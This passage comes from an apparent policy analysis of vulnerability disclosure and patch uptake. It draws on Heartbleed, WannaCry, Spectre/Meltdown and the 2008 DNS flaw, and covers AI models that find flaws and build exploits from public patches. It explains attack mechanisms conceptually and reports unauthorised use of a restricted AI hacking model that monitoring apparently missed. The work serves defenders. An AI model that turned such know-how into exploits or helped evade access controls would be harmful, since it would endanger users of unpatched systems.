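A longer list would be more useful to a thief, though it doesn't by itself make the software more dangerous. Anthropic's records include steps for reproducing each flaw, and often a working demonstration, which would save an attacker most of the work of searching. The six firms and the maintainers of 680 projects also hold copies of some reports, and any of them could suffer a break-in. Defenders also lose more of their head start the longer the flaws go unfixed. VulnCheck asked in June how many of the backlogged findings attackers would discover and use before Anthropic got to them.

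Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for others, for reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it is making the change because AI can now help write fixes and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a fix, down from 45.

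The new deadlines have exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows an extra 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress, and more for unusually difficult repairs. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner have no deadline.

A shorter disclosure deadline helps if it makes maintainers work faster, or if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway and publication lets users protect themselves. It does harm if maintainers are already working as fast as they can. Suppose 60 of every 100 serious flaws are still open after 30 days and 35 after 90 days. If maintainers don't speed up, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 means 60 flaws become public without a fix instead of 35.

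Even the old deadline was hard to keep. When Anthropic announced the change in November, it had not yet published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports.

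## How quickly do fixes reach the machines in use?

A released fix protects users only after they install it, and software makers often can't tell how many have. The best measurements date from 2014, when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in software that ran on a large share of web servers. Anyone could harmlessly test a server for the flaw over the internet, so outsiders could track the repairs from start to finish.

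### Heartbleed

The flaw was in OpenSSL, the encryption library. When two computers are connected, either can check that the other is still there by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, which the other sends back. Each request states how long its message is, and OpenSSL used that number without checking it. An attacker could send a tiny message and claim it was 64 kilobytes long. The server would reply with the message and whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or the private key that proves the site's identity. The fix discards any request whose stated length is longer than its actual message.

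*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) reconstructs who knew about the flaw and when. The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when a Google employee found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Two network companies heard privately, CloudFlare on 31 March and Akamai on 4 April. OpenSSL published the fix on 7 April, after learning that a second team had found the same flaw. Google therefore had 17 days to protect itself before the public announcement, which was how Cisco and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of the flaw.

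Two days after the announcement, the researchers began scanning the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses. They sent an empty heartbeat request, which unpatched servers answered and patched ones ignored, so the test never exposed private data. Their scanner sometimes timed out and recorded a vulnerable server as safe. This happened to between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers, so the true figures are slightly higher than these:

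| Time after the announcement | Popular encrypted sites still vulnerable | All encrypted web servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| At the announcement (estimate) | 24–55% | not known |
| 2 days | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| 8 weeks | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The biggest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none were after 48 hours. Among all popular sites, patching nearly stopped after two weeks.

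Two days after the announcement, ten networks, most of them owned by hosting or cloud companies, contained over half of the vulnerable servers. When several of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of all encrypted servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. But 56% of the machines still vulnerable on 24 April were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, and their owners probably had no way to patch many of them.

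The first attack that Durumeric and colleagues recorded came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By then most of the top 100 sites were safe, but another researcher's scan at about the same time found 630 vulnerable sites among the top 10,000, or about 15% of those that used encryption. Durumeric and colleagues found no earlier attempt in their traffic records from three research networks and a decoy server, some of which went back months. Widespread scanning before the announcement is therefore unlikely, at least in the periods the records cover, but an attacker could have used the flaw quietly against a few targets. After the announcement, the researchers counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. About two-thirds came from two popular services that scanned sites for Heartbleed, so the total overstates the number of real attacks.

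Patching also didn't undo any earlier theft. An attacker who had copied a site's private key could still impersonate the site, so its owner also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the file that links the key to the site) and revoke the old one. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable servers got the patch. One in seven of the sites that replaced their certificates kept the same key, so a stolen copy would still work. Counting patched servers therefore greatly overstated the recovery.

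### An experiment with warning emails

Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether emailing people would get more of them to patch. They excluded embedded devices and two organisations that did not manage the affected machines themselves, which left about 150,000 vulnerable machines. They looked up each machine's public contact address for reporting abuse and split these contacts at random into two groups. Group A got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. Group B got the same email on 7 May. The researchers scanned the machines every eight hours and counted a contact as having reacted once at least one machine on its list was safe.

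| | Group A (emailed 28 April) | Group B (not yet emailed) |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% had reacted | 10.8% |
| After 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The email raised the share of contacts that reacted within eight days by 12.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%. About one extra contact reacted for every eight emailed.

Because Group A was chosen at random, the other influences on patching in those weeks (news coverage, software updates and pressure from customers) should have affected both groups about equally, so the difference between the groups measures the email's effect. The scans alone could not have shown this effect, because they recorded when people patched but not why. If the researchers had emailed everyone on 28 April and scanned again eight days later, they might have credited the emails with the whole 39.5%, three times their real effect.

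Group B caught up after its own email, and about 57% of contacts in both groups had reacted within a couple of weeks. By then both groups had been emailed, so we can't tell whether the emails persuaded people who would never have patched or only hurried those who would have patched later. The measure was also generous, since a contact with a thousand vulnerable machines counted as having reacted after patching one. People who wrote back patched faster than people who didn't, but this comparison was not randomized, and people who answer such emails may be more careful.

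All 17 operators who filled in a short survey already knew about Heartbleed. Most often, they hadn't patched the machines because they had missed them or didn't control them. If that was typical, the emails worked by telling people which machines to patch, and more publicity would have done little.

Later experiments confirmed that warnings help, but found that the effect is small. A follow-up, summarised in a University of Maryland talk notice, varied who received the warning, how detailed it was and what language it was in. Writing directly to the network's own contact, with the details in the message, worked best. *Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, notes that the vast majority of vulnerable systems stayed unpatched even after the early notification campaigns.

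### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for flaws in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. A month later, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the US National Security Agency's exploit for one of those flaws. On 12 May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and copied itself to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the NHS trusts in England.

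Most of the computers infected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available for 59 days when the attack began. Britain's health service had also told its local organisations in March and April to install it. Some victims used Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer routinely released fixes, and Microsoft released a public fix for it only after the attack had begun. On 27 June, 105 days after the original fix and six weeks after WannaCry was widely reported, another destructive program called NotPetya used the same exploit to infect machines that were still unpatched.

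WannaCry is better evidence that having a fix two months early isn't enough than that patches help attackers, as is sometimes claimed. The criminals didn't have to work backwards from Microsoft's fix, because the Shadow Brokers had given them a finished exploit. The number of infections doesn't measure how much the fix achieved. Far more Windows computers escaped than were infected, but some of those that escaped were never reachable from an infected machine, and a researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

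Delays of this length still leave machines open to attack. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to company networks. Citrix released a fix on 30 June 2026, and 57 days later the US government listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. It added two flaws from 2015 to the same list that day.

### Installation times before and during Glasswing

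The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published that list since 2021, and most recent studies of installation concentrate on the flaws on it, which users have most reason to fix. According to the news site CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach report fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, adds that the share of flaws on which organisations had done nothing rose from 12% to 16%.

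Glasswing can't have caused this decline, because the incidents in the report happened between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The figures are useful as a baseline, and they suggest that users were falling behind on fixes before AI companies started reporting thousands of new flaws to makers.

Much of Verizon's data came from Qualys, a company that scans its customers' machines for known flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives Qualys's own analysis, which counts each flaw on each machine separately:

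| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of a listed flaw on a machine | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Cases fixed within 28 days | about 216 million | about 343 million |
| Cases still open after 28 days | about 80 million | about 184 million |

Organisations fixed almost 60% more cases in the first four weeks than they had a year earlier, but left more than twice as many open. About 9% of cases stay open long term. Abbasi concludes that people cannot patch much faster and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. His figures only partly support the first claim. In 2022 about 45% of cases were still open after 28 days, so organisations had been getting faster until 2025. Some of the rise in cases may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

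These numbers differ from the assumption in the game by Landolt and colleagues, in which 11% of machines install a patch each week until all of them have it. After four weeks, 44% of machines in the game are safe, compared with 65% of Qualys's cases. After ten weeks, every machine in the game is safe, but in practice some remain vulnerable. The game therefore underestimates how many machines are safe after the first month, at least for flaws under attack, and overestimates how many are eventually safe.

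Published medians for the same kind of flaw range from 9 days to 175. Qualys's 9 days covers only the cases that its customers closed, so it has the same fault as Anthropic's "two weeks to patch". Verizon's 43 days measures the time until an organisation has fully fixed a flaw. The 175 days comes from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), which used the security company Bitsight's scans of over a million organisations. Many of those organisations don't pay anyone to look for flaws, so this figure is probably closer to the experience of an ordinary school or small business. But Bitsight can see only machines that face the internet, and could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog.

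Edwards also found that flaws not on the list took a median of 621 days to disappear, which is the most important number for Glasswing. Nobody is known to have attacked most of the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, so users get the fix without reports of attacks to make them hurry. Part of the gap between 175 and 621 days is probably due to the greater severity of the listed flaws, and Edwards warns that the times depend heavily on severity. Many programs, including browsers, update themselves within days. Still, a head start of a few months is short compared with the time that many servers take to get an ordinary security fix.

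### Do deadlines help?

To speed up installation, a US government directive gave federal agencies a deadline, from 2021, for fixing each flaw on CISA's list, usually three weeks. Edwards found that organisations overall fixed only 40% of listed flaws by the deadline, and that federal agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadline. He takes this as a sign that the directive works. It may well, but unlike Durumeric and colleagues' emails, the deadlines were not assigned at random. Federal agencies also differ from other organisations in their budgets, staff and the other rules they follow. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the directive had no penalties for agencies that were late, so any effect it had came from reporting and pressure.

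A new directive replaced it on 10 June 2026. One reason CISA (2026) gives is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. According to Sistany, the directive sorts flaws by whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much control it would give them. A flaw that meets every condition must be fixed within three days. One in the lowest tier can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, whenever that happens.

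Sistany thinks this is sensible, because an agency that can't patch everything should start with the worst flaws. He objects that three of the four conditions are guesses about how likely someone else is to find and use the flaw, and that CISA chose them when such discoveries were rarer. A serious flaw that a Glasswing partner found deep in an internal system would go to the bottom of the queue, although an attacker with a similar model might soon find it too. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, so there are no results yet.

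In some cases, the directive also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. Most of the sites that patched Heartbleed and kept their old certificates skipped the equivalent step.

Installing patches faster also carries risks, because a patch can break the program it repairs. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) argues that a bad experience with one patch makes an organisation less willing to install the next. An AI developer that helps software makers release many hurried fixes could therefore delay the installation of later ones.

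### Attacks that follow a fix

Long before AI could read a software fix, the economists Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) used records of attacks on decoy computers to study whether publishing a fix attracts attackers. They found that publishing a fix reduced attacks if the flaw was already public. If the flaw had been secret, attacks spiked after the fix was published and then gradually declined. Most of Glasswing's fixes are for flaws that had been secret.

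Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers prefer to attack when defenders are busy. If that still holds, a program that releases fixes by the hundred creates the conditions in which full disclosure helps attackers most.

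Attackers once needed scarce skills to turn a fix into an attack. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them without help. It did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's public models, tested with their safeguards switched off, built fewer exploits.

Attackers no longer need access to a restricted model to build attacks from security fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. Firefox is open source, so its developers' fixes can become visible before the version containing them reaches users. Using only what was public when each version came out, the model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each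 attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing. Attempts on Chrome, which also cost about $100,000, failed.

The result shows that attackers could do this, but not that any have. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw that was not public. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next version should be harder to attack. But even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. The result also means that defenders can accidentally give attackers part of their head start. An attacker whose weaker model could not have found a flaw may still be able to exploit it once someone with Mythos Preview has found it and the software's maker has published the fix.

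Software makers can shorten this period or disclose less about the bugs they fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), but the changed code is still visible. Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, and both Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, because their attacks took less than two days to build.

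For some flaws, no user could install a fix in time. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) finds that, among flaws attackers are known to have used, the shares attacked by the day of disclosure or within a week of it rose from almost zero to 30–68% for recent flaws. The rise is partly an artefact, because CISA's list of such flaws began only in 2021 and older flaws could join it only years after their disclosure. The shares also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked.

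### When a fix lowers risk and when it raises it

Whether a fix lowers risk straight away depends on what attackers knew beforehand. Take a flaw on 1,000 machines that no attacker knows about yet. If nobody publishes a fix, suppose the chance that attackers find the flaw rises steadily to 10% over a year. If the maker publishes one, suppose the chance that attackers have an exploit is 10% after a week, 20% after four weeks, 25% after 90 days and 30% after a year. Multiplying that chance by the number of unpatched machines gives the expected number of machines open to attack:

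| Days since the fix | No fix published | Fix published, slow installation | Fix published, fast installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 65 (650 unpatched) | 10 (100 unpatched) |
| 28 | 8 | 70 (350 unpatched) | 4 (20 unpatched) |
| 90 | 25 | 38 (150 unpatched) | 2.5 (10 unpatched) |
| 365 | 100 | 27 (90 unpatched) | 1.5 (5 unpatched) |

The slow column roughly follows Qualys's figures for 28 days and for the long term, and the other values are invented. With slow installation, the fix raises risk for a little over four months and lowers it afterwards. Over the first 90 days, an average of 55 machines are open to attack with the fix and 12 without it, but over the whole year the average is 38 with the fix and 50 without it. With fast installation, the fix raises risk for only about three weeks.

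If attackers were already using the flaw, all 1,000 machines were open to attack before the fix, and every installation lowers risk from the first day. Better AI for attackers makes the early weeks after a fix more dangerous, but it also makes attackers more likely to find the flaw by themselves. If their chance of doing so within a year were 40% instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, the slowly installed fix would start to lower risk after about seven weeks. Heartbleed was probably closer to the 40% case. Attacks began within a day of the announcement, but a second team had already found the flaw, so keeping it secret for another year was not realistic.

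A company that runs the software only on its own servers can install a fix before telling anyone, which avoids the dangerous weeks between announcement and installation. Google did this with Heartbleed on the day it found the flaw. Cloud companies in Glasswing can do the same for their own services, but a maker of hospital equipment or office routers has to announce the fix and then wait for its customers to install it.

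## What happened when a few firms were warned early about Spectre and Meltdown?

In 2017, a researcher at Google found flaws in nearly every modern processor, and a few large cloud companies spent months secretly repairing their servers. Their smaller competitors, several operating-system projects and the US government learned of the flaws only in the final days before the news broke on 3 January 2018, or when it broke. This makes it possible to compare companies that were warned early with companies that were not.

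### How the flaws work

A processor can run instructions much faster than it can fetch data from memory. Instead of waiting for the data, it predicts which instructions come next and starts on them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. But any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. A program can work out what is in the cache by timing how long data takes to load.

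Horn (2018), who found the flaws, explains how an attacker can use this to read a secret one bit at a time. The attacker gets the processor to read the secret bit during a wrong guess and then fetch item A if the bit is 0 or item B if it is 1. The processor discards the bit, but the item it fetched stays in the cache, so the attacker can work out the bit by checking which item loads faster.

Meltdown lets an ordinary program read memory reserved for the core of the operating system. Spectre is a pair of related attacks that make the processor guess wrongly while it runs a victim's code, which leaks that code's data. All of these attacks require the attacker to be running code on the victim's machine already. Cloud companies were the most exposed because they rent the same hardware to many customers. In one of Horn's tests, a rented virtual machine read the memory of the computer hosting it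 at about 1,500 bytes a second.

No single update could stop all three attacks. Fixing Meltdown required changes to operating systems, while fixing Spectre required changes to the processors' built-in code, to the software that runs virtual machines, and to individual programs.

### Who knew, and when

Horn reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. His team at Google, Project Zero, normally publishes after 90 days. Intel (2018) explained in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Project Zero had extended the embargo to 9 January 2018 because the repairs needed so much coordination. The embargo would then have lasted 222 days.

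News of the flaws spread slowly and unevenly. SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown Spectre backstory* (2018) reports that Project Zero assumed Intel would tell the rest of Google, while the chip makers assumed Project Zero would. The companies worked separately for a few months before holding a joint meeting.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of the Linux operating system, first heard rumours of the flaws on 25 October. In *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response* (Kerner, 2018), Kroah-Hartman complains that Intel dealt separately with three companies that distribute Linux and didn't let developers talk to each other until the last week of December. By then, each company had developed a different solution. Intel left out Debian, a widely used version of Linux that volunteers maintain. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre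 in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports that developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system, had about eleven days' notice, right at Christmas.

Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, lists Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo among the companies warned early. A source told the Journal that the Chinese cloud company Alibaba was warned too. The US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency were not. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the disclosure of flaws for decades, also found out from the public announcement.

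Members of Congress asked why hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies had received no warning. Intel replied that telling them would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It also considered industrial control systems to be at low risk because they rarely run outside code. The first reason is sound as far as writing fixes is concerned, but a hospital or power company also needs time to test a fix before installing it. The chairmen of two congressional committees made this point in a follow-up letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

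### How outsiders worked it out

The flaws became public six days early because outsiders noticed the repairs. Linux developers work in public, and they were accepting changes that slowed computers down. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wasn't raising his usual objections. One observer, quoted in Willison's *14th January 2018* (2018), thought the changes looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". The Register, a technology news site, wrote about the flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day.

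Horn credits ten other researchers with reporting the flaws before they became public. The flaws had been in processors for about 20 years, yet several people found them within months of each other, partly because they were building on the same earlier work. The defenders' repairs also helped cause one of the rediscoveries. According to the Daily Herald, a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria found the flaw after noticing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working on a patch the team had designed.

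An attacker could have followed the same clues and kept quiet. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the Senate on behalf of CERT/CC that public information about the flaws began to appear in November 2017. The warned firms may therefore have lost their head start over a very attentive attacker about two months before the official announcement.

### Ready and unready companies

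The three largest cloud companies could reassure their customers on 3 January, in statements collected by Rama (2018), in *AWS, Other Top Clouds Respond to Processor Security Flaw*. Amazon had been installing its fixes since December, according to The Register's *Amazon* (2018). Smaller companies were only starting:

| Company | When it found out | Progress after the news broke |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | June 2017, by its own account | Fully updated by 3 January |
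| Amazon Web Services | By December 2017 | Nearly all rented servers protected on 3 January, and all of them by the next day |
| Microsoft Azure | Before the news broke | Most of its systems protected on 3 January; some customers still had to restart |
| DigitalOcean | From the news | Finished testing its fixes on 26 January, then began restarting servers |
| Joyent | From the news | Still "scrambling" weeks later |
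| Divio | From the news | Not fully back to normal three weeks later |

ServerPilot's *Cloud providers rebooting for Meltdown and Spectre mitigations* gives the date for DigitalOcean, whose customers waited at least 23 days longer than Google's. The gap partly reflects company size, because Google and Amazon have far larger security teams and would probably have finished first even if every company had heard on the same day. Comparing companies also misses a benefit that the early warning had for all of them. DigitalOcean could use fixes that the informed companies had spent months developing, and without the warning every company would have waited much longer.

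The uninformed companies also had trouble finding out what to do. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that DigitalOcean, OVH, Scaleway and several others set up a shared chat channel because the hardware makers had given them incomplete information. Divio switched its customers' sites to read-only while it waited for fixes. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, at first pointed people to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws. Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, called this "ridiculous" because nobody was selling a processor without the flaws. US-CERT later told users to install patches instead.

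The informed cloud companies were also the largest, so their early repairs protected a great many users at once, and the embargo was better for the public than it looks from the number of companies informed. Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" for this reason, although he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. His praise is more convincing because they had left his organisation out.

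Some fixes were faulty despite months of notice. Intel's updates made some machines unstable, and the company told customers to stop installing them. A Windows update left some computers with AMD processors unable to start. The first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 was worse than the flaw, because it let any user read the system's memory and take complete control of the machine. Manion blames the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, too little time. Secrecy probably contributed too. Jonathan Corbet, who edits a Linux news site, said that developers had to write the Spectre patches in secret, and that some of the patches didn't fix what they were supposed to.

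### Did the warning prevent attacks?

The best argument for the embargo comes from Kees Cook, who works on Linux security at Google. He asked what would have happened if the news had broken in July 2017, when users would have had to wait months for any fix. Compared with immediate publication, the embargo clearly shortened the time in which attackers could know about the flaws before defenders had a fix to install.

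Whether the early warning prevented many attacks is much less clear. Intel knew of no attacks when it wrote to Congress at the end of January. In March, *How Aussie cloud providers battled Spectre and Meltdown* (Braue, 2018) reported that the damage had been smaller than many had feared. Working Spectre exploits later turned up on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, but TechBeacon's *Spectre returns to haunt us* doubted that they were as alarming as the headlines suggested.

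As with Y2K, the lack of known attacks has more than one possible explanation. The flaws were hard to exploit. At the speed Horn measured, copying all 64 gigabytes of a server's memory would take about 17 months, so an attacker would need to know where the passwords or keys were. Horn's test also worked only against one outdated version of the host's operating system. Someone who can already run code on a machine often has easier ways to steal from it. An attack that only reads memory also leaves little trace, so some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

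The companies that weren't warned early provide a rough test. DigitalOcean and its peers were exposed for weeks after Horn published a detailed explanation of the flaws. If the early warning to other firms had been the main thing stopping attackers, they should have turned to these companies instead, but no such thefts are known. The difficulty of the attacks therefore probably did more to prevent thefts than the early warning did, at least by ordinary criminals.

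Intelligence services, however, have the patience and skill for such attacks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, told the Wall Street Journal it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew about Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners. There is no evidence that anyone misused the information, and Alibaba said the idea that it had passed anything on was baseless. If Williams is right, though, the embargo left American agencies and small cloud companies unaware of something a foreign intelligence service knew. In Commey's model, this is the main danger of restricting access, because the most capable attackers catch up before the excluded defenders do.

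### The DNS flaw of 2008

Ten years earlier, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up these addresses for users and store the answers. An attacker who sends a resolver a false answer before the real one arrives can redirect everyone who uses that resolver. The false answer has to include the right 16-bit number, so each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance. Previously, an attacker whose attempt failed had to wait for the stored real answer to expire before trying again. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for a new made-up name each time and putting the false address in the additional information that comes with an answer.

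The fix made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for network traffic. An attacker then had to guess the port as well, which made success about 16,000 times less likely.

CERT/CC ran this embargo, and *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) gives its timeline. A small group met at Microsoft on 31 March. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 software makers, who released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a talk on 7 August to give people a month to install the fixes, but outsiders reconstructed the attack, and the details were public by 21 July. Ready-made exploits appeared two days later, and the first confirmed attacks came on 30 July.

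Anyone who could see a resolver's questions could tell whether it had the fix, so researchers were able to measure installation directly. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, did this for Austria using the records of a server responsible for the country's web addresses, and Lendl updated the figures four days later:

| What researchers measured | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Home users (Faber) | 70% at release, 47% after the first weekend |
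| Servers inside organisations' networks (Faber) | 62% at release, 25% after a month |
| Busy resolvers in Austria (Lendl) | 66% after 13 days, 62% after 19 days |
| The same resolvers, weighted by number of questions (Lendl) | 50% after 13 days, 42% after 19 days |

Faber concluded that the approach had worked, that the long private period had added little risk, and that the planned month would have been long enough. He worked for the organisation that had coordinated the disclosure, but his figures allow a rough check. The share of vulnerable servers fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 points a week after that, so about 35% were still vulnerable on the day of the first confirmed attacks. If the secret had lasted the full month, that figure would have been about 25%, so the leak exposed roughly ten extra servers in every hundred.

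Those 25 had gone unpatched for more than a few days. eWeek's *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* describes a survey published months after the fix. More than 45% of the administrators who explained why they had not patched said they lacked the staff or other resources, and another 30% had not heard of the flaw.

### Choosing whom to tell

In both cases, the people who wrote the fixes got months of notice, while most of the people who had to install them got days or none. For DNS, software makers had 14 weeks and server operators had 13 days before the details came out. Telling the fix writers first makes sense, because a fix has to be written before anyone can install it. Intel's decision to warn only some cloud companies is harder to defend, because DigitalOcean's customers shared hardware just as Amazon's did and were exposed to the same attack.

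Intel argues in its defence that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. But a Microsoft manager quoted by TechTarget estimated that thousands of people across the industry had worked on the problem, and was shocked that they had kept it quiet for so long. The secret came out through public code, so excluding small companies did nothing to prevent that leak. CERT/CC also brought far more companies into the DNS embargo, and that secret held until the fixes were ready. Still, a larger group might have leaked the processor flaws sooner, and a leak in the summer of 2017 would have done much more harm than one in January.

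Fixes often end embargoes in this way. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that its finder had reported privately. In May 2026, a researcher with no inside knowledge saw the fix in Linux's public code, built a working exploit from it and published it five days before the agreed disclosure date. Jericho expects more such failures, because people who use the same AI tools will find the same flaws. However, all his examples are embargoes that went wrong. Manion could recall only a few cases, out of tens of thousands over 30 years, in which an organisation that CERT/CC had told privately leaked the information.

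Manion advises telling more people and keeping the secret for less time. Intel moved partly in that direction. When researchers published Foreshadow, a related processor flaw, in August 2018, Linux developers had received proper notice and had written their fixes together. Kroah-Hartman said Intel had "gotten better at this".

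## How long did defenders have before others gained the same capability?

The head start in Project Glasswing had no fixed end, unlike the Spectre embargo, which had an agreed end date and whose break was visible to everyone. The head start could end when outsiders used Mythos Preview without permission, someone stole or copied the model, unpublished findings leaked, or another developer built an equally capable model. Depending on which of these events is counted as the end, defenders had from no time to more than seven months after 7 April 2026.

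### Unauthorised use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond an outside vendor's system.

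The group apparently did no damage, but the way the incident came to light is worrying. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, notes that the users reportedly still had access two weeks after they first got it, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had not caught them. The public found out because somebody showed the evidence to a journalist, which a criminal gang or an intelligence service would not have done.

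A developer can search its logs for signs of an intruder, such as an account that is active in two countries at once. Logs are less useful for catching a partner's employee who misuses a legitimate account, because someone looking for flaws to exploit makes nearly the same requests as someone looking for flaws to fix.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. He also thinks China must already have the model if a random online group could get it. That is a guess, because the group's success doesn't show that anyone else found the same hole in the controls.

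His point about numbers is stronger. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 0.1% chance of a leak in a given month. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.999^50, or 5%. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gave a total of 200 for June, which would raise the chance to 18%. OpenAI had approved 2,000 by September, which would raise it to 86%. The 0.1% is invented, but for any small constant risk per organisation, the combined risk grows in the same way as a program expands.

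Two other reports are easy to confuse with the April incident. In March, Fortune reported that the unreleased model existed after a security lapse at Anthropic exposed details about it. The lapse gave nobody access to the model, so it didn't shorten the defenders' head start, but it did give attackers a reason to use their secret flaws before defenders fixed them. In June, news aggregators carried an allegation that someone had resold a test version of the model. Unlike Bloomberg's report, the allegation isn't supported by documents or a demonstration, so it can't be counted as a known leak until better evidence appears. If true, it would be more serious than the April incident, because people who pay for a restricted hacking model probably intend to hack with it.

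### Stolen and copied models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on private machines, without safeguards and without the developer logging its use. The developer might detect the theft from a large, unexplained data transfer, or the weights might appear online. Otherwise, the only sign may be a series of unusually skilful attacks, which investigators could just as easily attribute to skilful human attackers.

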